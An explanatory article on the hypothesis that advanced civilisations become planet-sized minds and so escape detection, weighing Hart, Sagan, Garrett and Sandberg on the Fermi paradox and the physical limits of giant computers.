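# Do advanced civilisations grow beyond detection? The "planet-sized brain" answer to the Fermi paradox and its critics

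## The silence that needs explaining

The Fermi paradox is the tension between reasons to expect many extraterrestrial civilisations and the lack of any sign of one. The Milky Way is old and holds hundreds of billions of stars, and astronomers have found more than 6,000 planets outside the Solar System. Yet nobody has found a signal, machine or visitor that scientists agree came from another civilisation. One of the dozens of explanations is that civilisations tend to turn into planet-sized brains as they age. These are hypothetical computers with the mass or size of a planet, each housing one mind or a society of minds. Such minds would escape our notice and have no wish to talk to us. How well this explains the silence depends partly on what the silence consists of and partly on how much an explanation has to cover.

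### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question with three colleagues over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in the summer of 1950. Eric Jones collected letters from all three in the 1980s for *Where Is Everybody?*. Emil Konopinski and Edward Teller remembered talking about flying saucers and faster-than-light travel on the walk to lunch. Konopinski also remembered a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed aliens for the city's missing rubbish bins, which let Jones date the lunch to 1950. Later, at the table, Fermi suddenly asked a question that Konopinski recalled as "But where is everybody?" and Herbert York as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" Teller remembered that everyone laughed because they understood at once that Fermi meant extraterrestrials.

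Fermi's own view of his question is much less clear. Teller thought that little came of it, except perhaps a remark that we live far from the busy centre of the Galaxy. York remembered Fermi making a series of estimates, from the chance of Earth-like planets to the likely duration of high technology, and concluding that visitors should have reached us long ago and many times over. York also remembered him explaining their absence by saying that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilisations might die too soon, but York told Jones to discount this part. None of the three accounts has Fermi concluding that extraterrestrials do not exist.

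Michael Hart took that step 25 years later in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He began with an observation he labelled Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. If such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, he argued, some would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the Galaxy as humans settled the Earth. He inferred from their absence that they do not exist. Hart knew this argument was too quick on its own, so he spent most of the paper trying to rule out the alternatives: that travel between stars is infeasible, that the others chose not to come, that they have not had time, or that they came and left.

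The case that interstellar travel is feasible rests on a fuel calculation. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about half a per cent of its rest energy, $Mc^2$. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent of the fuel's rest energy. If only a third of that ends up as motion, the ship needs 2.14 times its empty mass in fuel to get up to speed, which makes the loaded ship 3.14 times as heavy as the empty one. It must also carry the fuel for braking from the start, so the factor of 3.14 applies twice. The ship therefore leaves with about nine times its empty mass in fuel, which Hart thought modest.

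Suppose a species sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and the colonies later send out expeditions of their own. If they don't pause between voyages, the frontier moves outward at a tenth of light speed and covers most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony pauses for about as long as a voyage takes, the time roughly doubles. Hart allowed a generous 2 million years for the whole process and took the Galaxy to be about 10 billion years old. If extraterrestrials simply haven't had time to reach us, the first spacefaring species must have taken some 5,000 of these 2-million-year periods to appear, and we must have followed it within one. Hart judged that coincidence highly unlikely.

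The figure of 650,000 years is at the fast end of the proposed range. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of the debate, gave a range of one million to 100 million years, and some models allow as much as a billion. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, but according to a calculation that Ćirković relied on, Earth-like planets began to form more than 9 billion years ago and their median age is 6.4 billion years, give or take 0.7 billion. The typical one would then have a head start on us of nearly 2 billion years, which is enough for even the slow models. Such a head start may be less typical than this suggests. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, cite one count in which three quarters of the stars in the Galaxy's habitable region are older than the Sun and another in which only 53 per cent of nearby Sun-like stars are. But Hart's argument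 requires only one early starter.

Vidal and colleagues accept the timescales, estimating that a ship at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They still call Hart's inference flawed because people have barely looked.

### What could give a civilisation away

A technosignature is any observable trace of technology, whether or not its makers meant anyone to see it. Four kinds matter most in arguments about the silence, and astronomers have put very uneven effort into searching for them.

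Most of the attention has gone to deliberate signals. Radio searches began around 1960 and continue today. Recently, observers at two sites listened to K2-18b, a planet whose air may contain a gas that living things produce on Earth, and found no good candidate signal. A null result like this doesn't rule out a transmitter, because a listener has to guess where to point, when to listen, what frequency to use and what form the signal would take, and a wrong guess about any of these could miss it.

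Radio leakage is the broadcasting and radar that a civilisation lets escape by accident. Our own early television signals passed the nearby star Tau Ceti decades ago. Leakage could reveal a civilisation that isn't trying to contact us, but it is fainter than a beacon aimed at us, so the same telescope can check fewer stars for it. Leakage may also be temporary, because signals sent on narrow, directed beams would miss us.

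Waste heat is the hardest trace for a civilisation to avoid, because any working system must eventually give off the energy it uses, usually as infrared light. The usual example is a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures that captures most of a star's light and must then re-emit that energy as heat. Astronomers have run several infrared searches, and Ćirković reported in 2009 that nobody had found a civilisation operating on the scale of a whole galaxy.

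Then there are probes and settlements, the traces that Hart's argument is about. One might think the Solar System at least is well explored. Vidal and colleagues list how finely spacecraft have mapped it:

| Body | Smallest detail in the maps |
|---|---|
| Moon | 0.5 m |
| Mars | 1 m for 1 per cent of the surface, 100 m for the whole |
| Mercury | 250 m |
| Venus | 1 km |
| Moons of Uranus | about 10 km |

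The lunar images are sharp enough to show the Apollo astronauts' tracks, but nobody has systematically searched the full set for anything else. On Earth, artefacts would probably not survive in any form we could find for more than about 4 million years, less than a thousandth of the planet's history. Fact A is therefore strong evidence against a thriving colony, which is all Hart claimed, since he allowed that visitors might have come and gone. It is much weaker evidence against a small probe that is dormant in the asteroid belt, or one that arrived and fell silent before there were humans.

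How easy a civilisation is to see depends a good deal on how much energy it uses. The standard yardstick is the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Vidal and colleagues give it as a formula,

$$K = 2 + \frac{1}{10}\log_{10}\frac{P}{L_\odot}$$

where $P$ is the power a civilisation uses and $L_\odot$ is the power output of the Sun. Each whole step in $K$ multiplies the power by ten billion. Their figures, in round powers of ten except for humanity's:

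| Level | Power | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2021 | 2 × 10¹³ W | $K$ of about 0.67 |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ W | the energy budget of a planet |
| Type II | 10²⁶ W | the output of a star like the Sun |
| Type III | 10³⁶ W | the output of some 10 billion such stars |

If its power use kept growing at the rate of recent decades, humanity would reach Type I on the Kardashev scale around the year 2500. The scale measures only power use, so a planet-sized brain has no fixed place on it, because a computer's mass does not determine how much power it uses.

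### Hidden, uninterested, or staying at home

Discussions of the silence often confuse the claims that we cannot detect other civilisations, that they do not want contact, and that they do not spread. *The Great Silence* (1983), an early attempt by the astronomer and novelist David Brin to catalogue the explanations, partly separates these claims. According to a lecturer's summary, also titled *The 'Great Silence'*, Brin's calculation has one factor for the number of neighbouring systems a species has settled and another for whether it approaches or avoids us. The second factor still combines aliens keeping away with humans searching in the wrong way.

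Whether a civilisation is interested in us, whether it expands and whether we could detect it are separate questions. A civilisation with no interest in us might run a Dyson sphere, whose waste heat an infrared telescope could detect. Another might never leave home yet broadcast for a million years. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that intelligent species may be unable to sustain exponential growth, which would explain the absence of settlers without assuming that civilisations are undetectable or uninterested in us. A civilisation could also spread everywhere and remain hard to spot if it used very small probes.

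The planet-sized brain hypothesis, in its basic form, is about the first two claims. Civilisations grow into minds that we do not notice and that take no interest in us. Hart's argument is about the third. However withdrawn such a mind was, Fact A would still be unexplained if its makers or its own offshoots kept settling new systems. Answering Hart requires the further claim that becoming such a mind also ends expansion, and that claim needs its own support.

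### Why one exception is enough

Hart raised the objection that has done the most damage to explanations based on aliens' motives, which is that they must hold for every species at every stage of its history after it learns to travel between stars. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega cared only for spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC, that would explain why they did not come here then. It would not explain why their descendants felt the same one or two thousand years later, or why no one came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

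Brin named the general principle non-exclusivity. In the lecture summary's version, one should expect diversity unless some mechanism enforces conformity. Ćirković restates it as a preference for explanations that rest on few independent causes. A thousand civilisations that each blow themselves up need a thousand separate accidents, whereas one burst of gamma rays could sterilise a large part of the Galaxy. In his paper's conclusion, which Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprinted, Brin found only two hypotheses wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusivity. The two, which he called depressing, were "Deadly Probes", in which self-copying machines destroy young civilisations, and "Ecological Holocaust", in which earlier waves of settlers stripped our region of the Galaxy and left it empty.

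If there are many civilisations, nearly all of them must stay quiet to explain the silence. If each of 10,000 civilisations, a number Hart used for illustration, independently has a 99 per cent chance of staying quiet, about 100 will still be visible. For even odds that none is visible, each needs about a 99.993 per cent chance of staying quiet. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, make the same point about self-destruction, which would do little to resolve the paradox if only 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves.

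Two things weaken this requirement. First, the calculation assumes that civilisations behave independently, so it doesn't apply to a cause that affects them all alike. Second, an exception only counts if we would detect it. A settlement wave that starts anywhere in the Galaxy reaches us in time, so the requirement applies in full to settlers, but we wouldn't detect a leaky radio transmitter on the far side of the Galaxy.

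### Three families of answers

The proposed answers fall roughly into three groups, according to whether the others are rare, die, or are there but unseen.

The first group of answers rejects the expectation behind the paradox. Life may seldom start, or may seldom get past microbes. The best-known version is Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's Rare Earth hypothesis, which holds that complex life depends on an unlikely combination of circumstances, including a large moon and plate tectonics. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reach a similar conclusion by taking proper account of how uncertain the scientific estimates are. They find it was never unlikely that we would be alone in the Milky Way. These answers satisfy non-exclusivity because they leave no other civilisations that could be exceptions.

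In the second group, civilisations arise but something ends them, whether a war, a runaway technology or a natural catastrophe. These explanations work only if the endings have a common cause. The standard example of one that fails is nuclear war, which would have to happen separately on each of 10,000 planets.

The third group of explanations holds that other civilisations exist now but we don't notice them. The usual example is the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973 and in which they have set the Earth aside as a wildlife reserve. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) bluntly states its familiar weakness, that only one civilisation needs to break the agreement to leave us alone. The planet-sized brain hypothesis also belongs in this group, since its minds would exist now without our noticing. Ćirković, however, puts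 the broader idea that civilisations transform themselves into something unrecognisable, which he calls transcendence, among the catastrophe explanations, because the change would be sudden.

The hypothesis has an advantage over the zoo hypothesis in that it needs no treaty between civilisations. If growth pushes every civilisation towards the same end, because of physics or the nature of large minds, then their silence has a single cause and the non-exclusivity objection does not apply. Ćirković did not accept this, since nobody could say how closely correlated such transformations would be across the Galaxy or what they would involve.

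## The argument that growing minds become undetectable

The planet-sized brain hypothesis has no known founding paper. The name for the minds themselves is a little easier to trace. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, used "Jupiter brain" in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) for a computer on the scale of a planet or beyond, and thought the term probably came from Perry Metzger. The idea that such minds account for the silence came together piecemeal, in the writings of a rocket pioneer, several astronomers and a historian of science, most of whom argued for only some of its steps. In its strongest form it runs like this:

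1. Civilisations that survive keep increasing their capacity to think.
2. As they do so, their thinking moves from evolved bodies to machines.
3. The machines merge into a few very large minds, up to the mass or size of a planet.
4. Minds of that size gain little from talking to beings like us, so they neither signal nor visit.
5. Whatever traces they leave by accident are ones we would not recognise.

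The first three premises are about growth, and the last two are about communication, including unintended signals. The communication premises would explain the silence on their own, since a civilisation that sends no signals, deliberate or accidental, is silent at any size. The growth premises give a reason why every old civilisation would end up that way, which is needed to meet the non-exclusivity requirement.

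The argument fails in different ways depending on which step is false. If civilisations level off at about our stage, old ones could go on broadcasting for a million years and should be the easiest to hear. If thinking stays in biological bodies, those bodies limit the size of a mind, and the gap between them and us may stay small enough for conversation. If the machines never merge, an old civilisation is a crowd of separate minds with separate plans. All of them must keep quiet for the argument to hold, so the non-exclusivity problem reappears inside each civilisation. If some giant minds want to talk, they can build a beacon that we could hear, however strange their own technology is. And if they leave traces we would recognise, our telescopes should eventually find them, even if they have no interest in us.

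None of the five premises rules out settling other systems, so Hart's argument still needs a separate answer.

### Why minds would grow and merge

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out much of the theory of spaceflight, had several of these ideas by the early 1930s, and Ćirković credits him with the first discussion of the paradox in print. In *Creatures of higher levels of development than humans* (1933), he argued that humanity is very young and that few planets should be in their infancy at any one time, so most inhabited planets must hold beings far older and more capable than we are. A planet catches only about a billionth of its sun's light, and Tsiolkovsky saw no reason for such beings to waste the rest. He thought they would build dwellings in the space around their star, capture all its energy and multiply billions of times over.

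He also imagined them uniting under elected rulers, one for each planet, one for each solar system, and perhaps eventually one for the whole universe. He recognised that light would take 200 million years to cross the universe as astronomers then knew it, so local councils would decide most things better. But he suggested that some undiscovered medium might carry signals millions or billions of times faster than light. Physicists have found no such medium, and the signal delay is a large part of why later writers expect great minds to be compact.

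Tsiolkovsky's mature civilisations also fit the hypothesis poorly, because they would be conspicuous. A population that captures all of its star's light has a Dyson sphere, which should glow in the infrared.

He came closer to the idea of a giant mind in *Living Beings in the Cosmos*, which treats brain size as a problem in mechanics. He thought the human brain could safely grow to two or three times its present size on Earth. Lower gravity allows bigger bodies, and for animals of the same shape, brain mass rises with the cube of the factor by which gravity is reduced. Half of Earth's gravity therefore allows a brain eight times as large, and the Moon's gravity allows one 216 times as large. In free space, weight would not limit brain size, but the complexity of a large brain and of the organs that feed it still would.

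The strangest version comes second-hand from the biophysicist Alexander Chizhevsky. In *The Theory of Cosmic Eras*, written down about 30 years after the event and published only in 1977, he recalled a 1932 conversation in which Tsiolkovsky predicted that humanity would finally turn from matter into "radiant" energy, a single idea filling space. This change can't explain why nobody can see the oldest civilisations, because Tsiolkovsky expected it only after hundreds of billions of years of spreading and flourishing, and the universe is less than 14 billion years old.

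The modern growth premise comes mostly from Steven Dick, a historian of science who worked at NASA. Dick proposed the Intelligence Principle in a 2003 paper, which Ćirković and Bradbury quote at length in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. The principle is that the central force in cultural evolution is the drive to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." Since machines can probably outthink brains, he expected most of the intelligence in an old universe to be postbiological, meaning that machines do the thinking. In *The Postbiological Universe*, Dick (2006) complained that people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) expect civilisations much older than ours yet typically assume that their members are flesh and blood.

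Dick assumed this principle rather than deriving it, and it is easy to think of human societies that put faith, comfort or safety ahead of intelligence. Two later arguments are meant to justify it. Sandberg argues that if parts of a civilisation compete for any limited resource, those that expand their reach do better. Their expansion creates new demands, and the need to process information grows exponentially until it meets a physical limit. Ćirković and Bradbury, an astronomer and a computer scientist whose paper circulated in 2005 and was published in 2006, argue from a civilisation's goals. They suppose that in the long run it pursues either pleasure or the greatest achievements it can manage, and that either way it wants as much computing as it can get, done as efficiently as possible. Of the eight assumptions they list, they call this the most controversial.

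The move from bodies to machines is easier to defend. In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American, 2023), Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit organic brains but not electronic computers, and that we may already be near those limits. They think machines may overtake us within a century or two and then go on developing for billions of years. Human-level organic intelligence would then be a brief stage in any civilisation's history. Since other civilisations could be far older than ours, the chance of observing one during that stage is tiny. Machines also need neither water nor air, and Rees and Livio suggest, much as Tsiolkovsky did for large brains, that they might prefer zero gravity.

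Merging has the least support of the three. Dick's principle doesn't specify how many minds a civilisation contains. Sandberg gives a reason for concentrating the hardware, because the faster a computer runs, the more it computes while a signal crosses it, so a fast system should be as small as its other limits allow. But he also expects individual beings to live as software, and one compact computer could house billions of them. Such a society has no obvious reason to be unanimous about ignoring us.

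In a blog post, *Group Organisms and Fermi Paradox* (2014), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel supposed that the members of a civilisation might literally merge into superorganisms, perhaps one the size of a planet or a few the size of nations. He thought this would help with the paradox only if there were one or a few superorganisms, not millions across many star systems. Colonising space would therefore have to be slow compared with a superorganism's life expectancy. He found that "somewhat plausible" but denied that it could fully solve the paradox.

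Ćirković and Bradbury argue that, past some threshold of complexity, a mind can hardly send an intelligent part of itself far away, because communication delays would cut that part off. A giant mind would therefore gain nothing by scattering pieces of itself over the Galaxy. They compare advanced civilisations to city-states, which they regard as a longer and stronger tradition in human history than empire. They expect such civilisations to be small, efficient and hard to see from afar, and to move to colder parts of the Galaxy, where computing takes less energy. But their argument allows for small drones, and Hart's question applies to those too.

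Rees and Livio give a different reason. They argue that natural selection favoured aggressive and expansionist creatures, but it does not shape machines that design their successors. Such machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. Hart's reply about the contemplative inhabitants of Vega applies to these machines too.

The argument for growth also conflicts with the argument for staying put. If minds grow because their parts compete for resources, as Sandberg supposes, then the competition that produces a planet-sized brain also gives some competitors a reason to take the next star. The hypothesis works better if minds grow for Dick's reason, a drive to know more, since a mind can satisfy that drive, at least for a while, by reorganising the matter it already has.

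### Why they would not call

Tsiolkovsky had a theory of growth and also an explanation for why we had seen no sign of other civilisations. In *Planets are inhabited by living creatures* (1933), he answered two objections to their existence. The first was that they would have visited us. He replied that native Australians and Americans had waited many thousands of years for Europeans to arrive, and that our visitors may not have come yet. The second was that they would have shown us some sign. He replied that our instruments were too weak to pick it up, and that telling us might do harm, even set off massacres. His deeper reason was that higher beings can't hold a reasoned conversation with us, just as we can't with dogs or monkeys.

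Tsiolkovsky thought higher beings could not yet converse with us because of our limits, whereas the modern premise is that they would gain nothing by it. In other writings, he suggested that advanced beings deliberately leave us alone in the hope that we will develop "a new and wonderful stream of life" to renew their own. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000), who report this view in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence*, see it as an early form of the zoo hypothesis.

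Ćirković and Bradbury argue that civilisations built on optimised computing hardware have "little need for conversations" with individuals, or even whole civilisations, whose capacity for thought is trillions of times smaller than their own. They add that such civilisations may still want us to develop undisturbed, because contact would spoil our chance of finding a better computer design by "dumb luck". Even a vast mind can't prove its own design is the best, because there are so many possible ways to build a computer from molecules.

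If the planet-sized brain hypothesis assumes that advanced civilisations want to leave us undisturbed, it becomes a version of the zoo hypothesis, with its familiar weakness, and implies that someone is watching us. It is stronger if it assumes only that they are indifferent to us.

### Sagan's communication horizon

In *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973), the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even if technology advances slowly, civilisations well ahead of us will use technologies and know laws of nature that are beyond us, and will probably have "minimal interest" in communicating with us. He called the point at which this happens the communication horizon and put it, for the sake of argument, about 1,000 years ahead of us. Combined with earlier rough estimates of how many civilisations there are, that left about one technical civilisation in 10,000 within our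 reach. The nearest of these would be some 10,000 light-years away, so a question and its answer would take 20,000 years.

If technical civilisations last ten million years on average and we can deal with them for only 1,000 of those years, about one in 10,000 is inside the horizon at any moment. The 1,000 years is a guess, and the result is proportional to it.

Sagan explained the intuition with an analogy in his book *The Cosmic Connection*. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, reproduces the passage. People in an isolated valley in New Guinea talk to neighbouring valleys by runner and by drum. If asked how a very advanced society would communicate, they might suggest an extremely fast runner or "an improbably large drum." Meanwhile the world's radio traffic passes around and through them.

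The analogy is persuasive about messages that people send to one another by means the valley doesn't know. It is weaker about everything else an advanced society does, since the people in the valley would notice an aeroplane. Sagan also did not think the horizon hid everyone. He allowed that a very small fraction of advanced societies might choose to announce themselves to beginners by "antique" methods such as radio. To find them, he recommended much larger radio telescopes, or pointing smaller ones at nearby galaxies, where a single observation takes in a huge number of stars. Such societies would make a search more promising, but they weaken the horizon as an explanation of the silence, because they are the kind of exception that the non-exclusivity requirement rules out.

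We could also miss messages that rely only on known physics. Ćirković and Bradbury recall that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested at a conference in 1971 that ordinary searches might be hopeless because nobody could tell a signal from random noise. Efficient compression removes the repetition and patterns that a listener uses to recognise a message. Rees and Livio give the example of a radio engineer who knows only the amplitude modulation of early broadcasting and would struggle with modern wireless. They expect that anything we detect will more likely be a by-product or malfunction of some very complex machine than a message we can decode. However, a signal that looks like noise still carries energy, so its transmitter would still be a bright source in the sky, and with luck an odd enough one to attract attention.

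### Garrett's shrinking window

Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, replaced Sagan's fixed horizon with one that depends on how fast a civilisation's technology improves. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett 2025) starts from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate how many civilisations we might hear. The equation multiplies the rate at which stars form by factors for planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by $L$, the time for which a civilisation communicates. Garrett replaces $L$ with $\tau_d$, the time for which a civilisation produces technosignatures that our present instruments can detect. With optimistic values for the other terms, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at any time is about $0.01\,\tau_d$, with $\tau_d$ in years.

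To find $\tau_d$ he describes a civilisation's general level of technology by a single number, $K$, which has nothing to do with the Kardashev scale. He assumes that it grows exponentially at a constant rate $\alpha$:

$$K(t) = K_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

We can detect technology only between two levels. Below $K_{\min}$ it is too weak to show up across interstellar distances, and above $K_{\max}$ it relies on physics or media that we don't know. The civilisation reaches the lower level at time $\ln(K_{\min}/K_0)/\alpha$ and the upper one at $\ln(K_{\max}/K_0)/\alpha$. Subtracting the first from the second removes the starting level $K_0$ and leaves the length of the window:

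$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

The rate $\alpha$ equals $\ln 2$ divided by the technology's doubling time, so the window lasts one doubling time for each doubling between the bottom and the top of the detectable range. Garrett takes this range to be a factor of a million, his estimate of how much a technology improves before it becomes obsolete. A million is about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20 doubling times.

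Garrett draws on the inventor Buckminster Fuller for the doubling times. Fuller estimated that human knowledge doubled about every 100 years until around 1900 and every 25 years by 1950. The five-year figure is Garrett's own assumption for an era when artificial intelligence speeds up research in every field. The last row of the table is for machines that improve themselves.

| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Detectable period | Detectable civilisations in the Galaxy |
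|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (pre-industrial) | 100 years | about 2,000 years | 20 |
| Moderate (mid to late 20th century) | 25 years | about 500 years | 5 |
| Rapid (early machine intelligence) | 5 years | about 100 years | 1 |
| Postbiological | 1 year or less | about 20 years or less | 0.2 or fewer |

Garrett calculates the last column only for windows of 100 to 200 years, which give one or two civilisations. The other entries follow from the same formula. Most of the reduction comes from having a limited window at all. If civilisations stayed detectable for ten million years, the formula would give 100,000 of them. Even the slowest case, a window of 2,000 years, leaves only 20, few enough for today's patchy searches to have missed. With machine intelligence, the number falls from 20 to less than one.

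A civilisation that is detectable for only 20 years is easy to miss. Its detectable signals spread out as a shell 20 light-years thick, which crosses the Galaxy at the speed of light and passes any given planet once. Astronomers on that planet have 20 years to look in the right direction with the right equipment. If Sagan's estimate used 20 years instead of 1,000, one civilisation in 500,000 would be within reach.

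The result hardly depends on the factor of a million. A factor of $10^{10}$ makes the window 1.7 times as long, and $10^{15}$ makes it 2.5 times as long. The result depends much more on the assumption of steady exponential growth. Individual technologies follow S-shaped curves, rising fast and then levelling off, but Garrett argues that a whole civilisation's progress adds many such curves together and looks roughly exponential until physical limits intervene. His argument requires only 20 doublings without a stall, though he grants that a moratorium, a disaster or the cost of replacing old infrastructure could cause one. In *SETI's blind spot*, a short restatement, Garrett (2026) describes the formula as a first approximation that uses the average growth rate over the detectable period.

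The weakest part is the upper limit, $K_{\max}$. The formula shows how quickly a civilisation would become undetectable if sufficiently advanced technology is invisible to us. The argument assumes this invisibility, as Sagan did, and assuming faster growth does not support it.

Garrett's evidence comes from our own radio history. From about 1930 to 1990, the Earth's radio output came mostly from a small number of powerful transmitters broadcasting narrowband signals, the kind that most searches look for. Since then it has shifted to billions of weak, mobile, broadband devices. So a civilisation can abandon a recognisable technology within a human lifetime. But in simulations by Garrett and two colleagues, a sufficiently advanced listener could still detect the combined broadband emissions of the Earth's mobile networks and radar.

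Not every trace has an upper limit of this kind. Garrett himself recommends looking for Dyson spheres and other large structures, because they follow from the conservation of energy whatever technology their builders use, and he thinks they would last for millions of years. He also mentions beacons that keep transmitting for millennia after their makers have moved on, though he thinks we might already have found those, and advanced machines that build better beacons to be noticed. Any of these would keep a civilisation visible long after its everyday technology had become undetectable to us. The window therefore applies to one class of technosignature at a time, and the 20-year figure applies best to accidental radio leakage.

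Within those limits, Garrett's argument can accommodate a good deal of variety between civilisations, which an explanation that relies on shared motives cannot. He expects growth rates to vary widely and slow growers to be the most likely to be found, but even a slow one is detectable for only about 2,000 years. His argument also assumes less than the planet-sized brain hypothesis. It requires only that a civilisation's technology keeps improving and ends up beyond our instruments, regardless of whether its machines merge, how large they become or whether they care about us. Evidence for a short detection window would therefore support the general idea that civilisations outgrow detection, but it wouldn't show whether they do so by becoming giant minds.

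## What physics allows a planet-sized brain to do

The hypothesis requires that a very large computer can think as a single mind, because separate minds sharing the computer might not all keep quiet. Sandberg worked out the physical limits on such machines in his 1999 paper and returned to them in a 2014 essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* The most troublesome limits are the time a signal takes to cross the machine and the heat the machine has to shed.

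### Keeping the parts in step

Whether a signal delay is long or short depends on how fast the computer's parts work. Sandberg therefore divides the latency $L$, the time a signal takes to travel from one part of the system to another, by $t$, the time a part needs for one processing cycle. If $L/t$ is below one, the signal arrives in less than one cycle. If it is a million, a part completes a million cycles while it waits for the signal.

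The ratio of signal delay to the time one processing cycle takes is fairly close to one in the human brain, in microchips and on the Internet. In the brain, signal delays range from a few milliseconds to about 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio is roughly 0.1 to 10. For a microchip that runs at a billion cycles a second, with signals travelling at a tenth of light speed, it is about 0.3. In 1999, Sandberg put it at about 3 for the whole Internet.

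The longest straight path through a sphere of radius $R$ is $2R$, and no signal crosses it faster than light, at speed $c$. Keeping the ratio at or below one therefore requires

$$R \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

For a radius of 6,000 km, a little less than the Earth's, $t$ must be at least 0.04 seconds, so the system can stay synchronised only at 25 cycles a second or fewer. If a part has to send a request and wait for the reply, the signal travels both ways and the limit drops to 12 or 13. For one-way signals, a body as wide as Jupiter would be limited to about two cycles a second. By the same formula, a machine with nanosecond cycles can stay synchronised only out to a radius of 15 cm. An Earth-sized planet built from today's chips would have a ratio of signal crossing time to cycle time of about 40 million.

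Faster components make signal delays a bigger problem. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd described the "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast as the laws of physics permit. Each of its bits could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, or billions of times while a signal crosses the machine. Compressing the machine reduces that number, but it falls to one only when the machine is so dense that it becomes a black hole.

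### One mind or many

A planet-sized machine would have to run at 25 cycles a second throughout only if every part had to wait for every other part. Sandberg avoids this limit with a hierarchy. Small groups of parts keep in step among themselves and run as fast as their size permits. These groups exchange results with one another less often, and the top level, which spans the planet, runs slowest. For example, units 15 cm in radius could run at a billion cycles a second, regions 150 km in radius at a thousand, and the whole planet at 25.

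Sandberg takes the human brain as evidence that a mind can work despite internal delays. The brain as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds, but people often react faster because low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own, and slower ones step in when needed. The conscious mind tends to credit itself with actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier. It also experiences itself as a unit despite these delays and, Sandberg notes, even after the loss of the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves. He conjectures that a mind with many more levels could be much larger without losing its unity, because the top level would experience the work of the fast levels as its own.

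The human brain is a weak basis for generalising about planet-sized ones. Its ratio of signal-crossing time to local processing time never gets far above ten, while a planet's would run to tens of millions. It is also unclear what makes a hierarchy a mind. A national government has quick local offices and a slow centre, but few people believe that a country has thoughts of its own. Latency doesn't determine whether a planet-sized hierarchy is a mind or a bureaucracy. That would depend on how much its parts share and how far the top level shapes what they do, both of which are matters of design.

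### Getting rid of the heat

Any computer that discards information gives off heat, however well its engineers build it. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics forbids that loss of disorder unless disorder rises by at least as much somewhere else, and in practice it leaves the machine as heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer:

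$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is a hundred times lower, which is one reason some writers expect old civilisations to seek out cold places. Present computers use around 100 million times the room-temperature minimum, according to Hannah Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), a study of how much computing a given region of space can sustain.

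Sandberg imagines a block of molecular circuitry with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, all switching 10¹⁵ times a second. Even at the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, it would produce 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

Large machines have a further problem, which is that volume grows faster than surface. Suppose each cubic metre of a sphere gives off $P$ watts, and the heat leaves only as radiation from the surface. A surface at temperature $T$ radiates $\sigma T^4$ watts per square metre, where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. In a steady state the heat produced equals the heat radiated:

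$$\frac{4}{3}\pi R^3 P = 4\pi R^2 \sigma T^4$$

Solving for the radius gives the largest sphere that can cool itself this way:

$$R = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P}$$

In the 2014 essay, Sandberg set $T$ at 3,600 K, the temperature above which molecular matter melts. The formula then becomes about 29,000 km divided by $P$.

| What produces the heat | Watts per cubic metre | Largest radius at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|
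| Current processors | 100,000,000 | 29 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic at full speed | 61,787 | 470 m |
| Tissue as active as the human brain | 14,300 | 2 km |
| A planet-sized system | about 5 | 6,000 km |

Quantum-dot logic is a proposed kind of circuit that represents bits by the positions of single electrons. A planet-sized machine must limit its heat output to between 1 and 10 watts per cubic metre. One with a radius of 6,000 km could therefore produce only about one three-thousandth as much heat per unit volume as human brain tissue.

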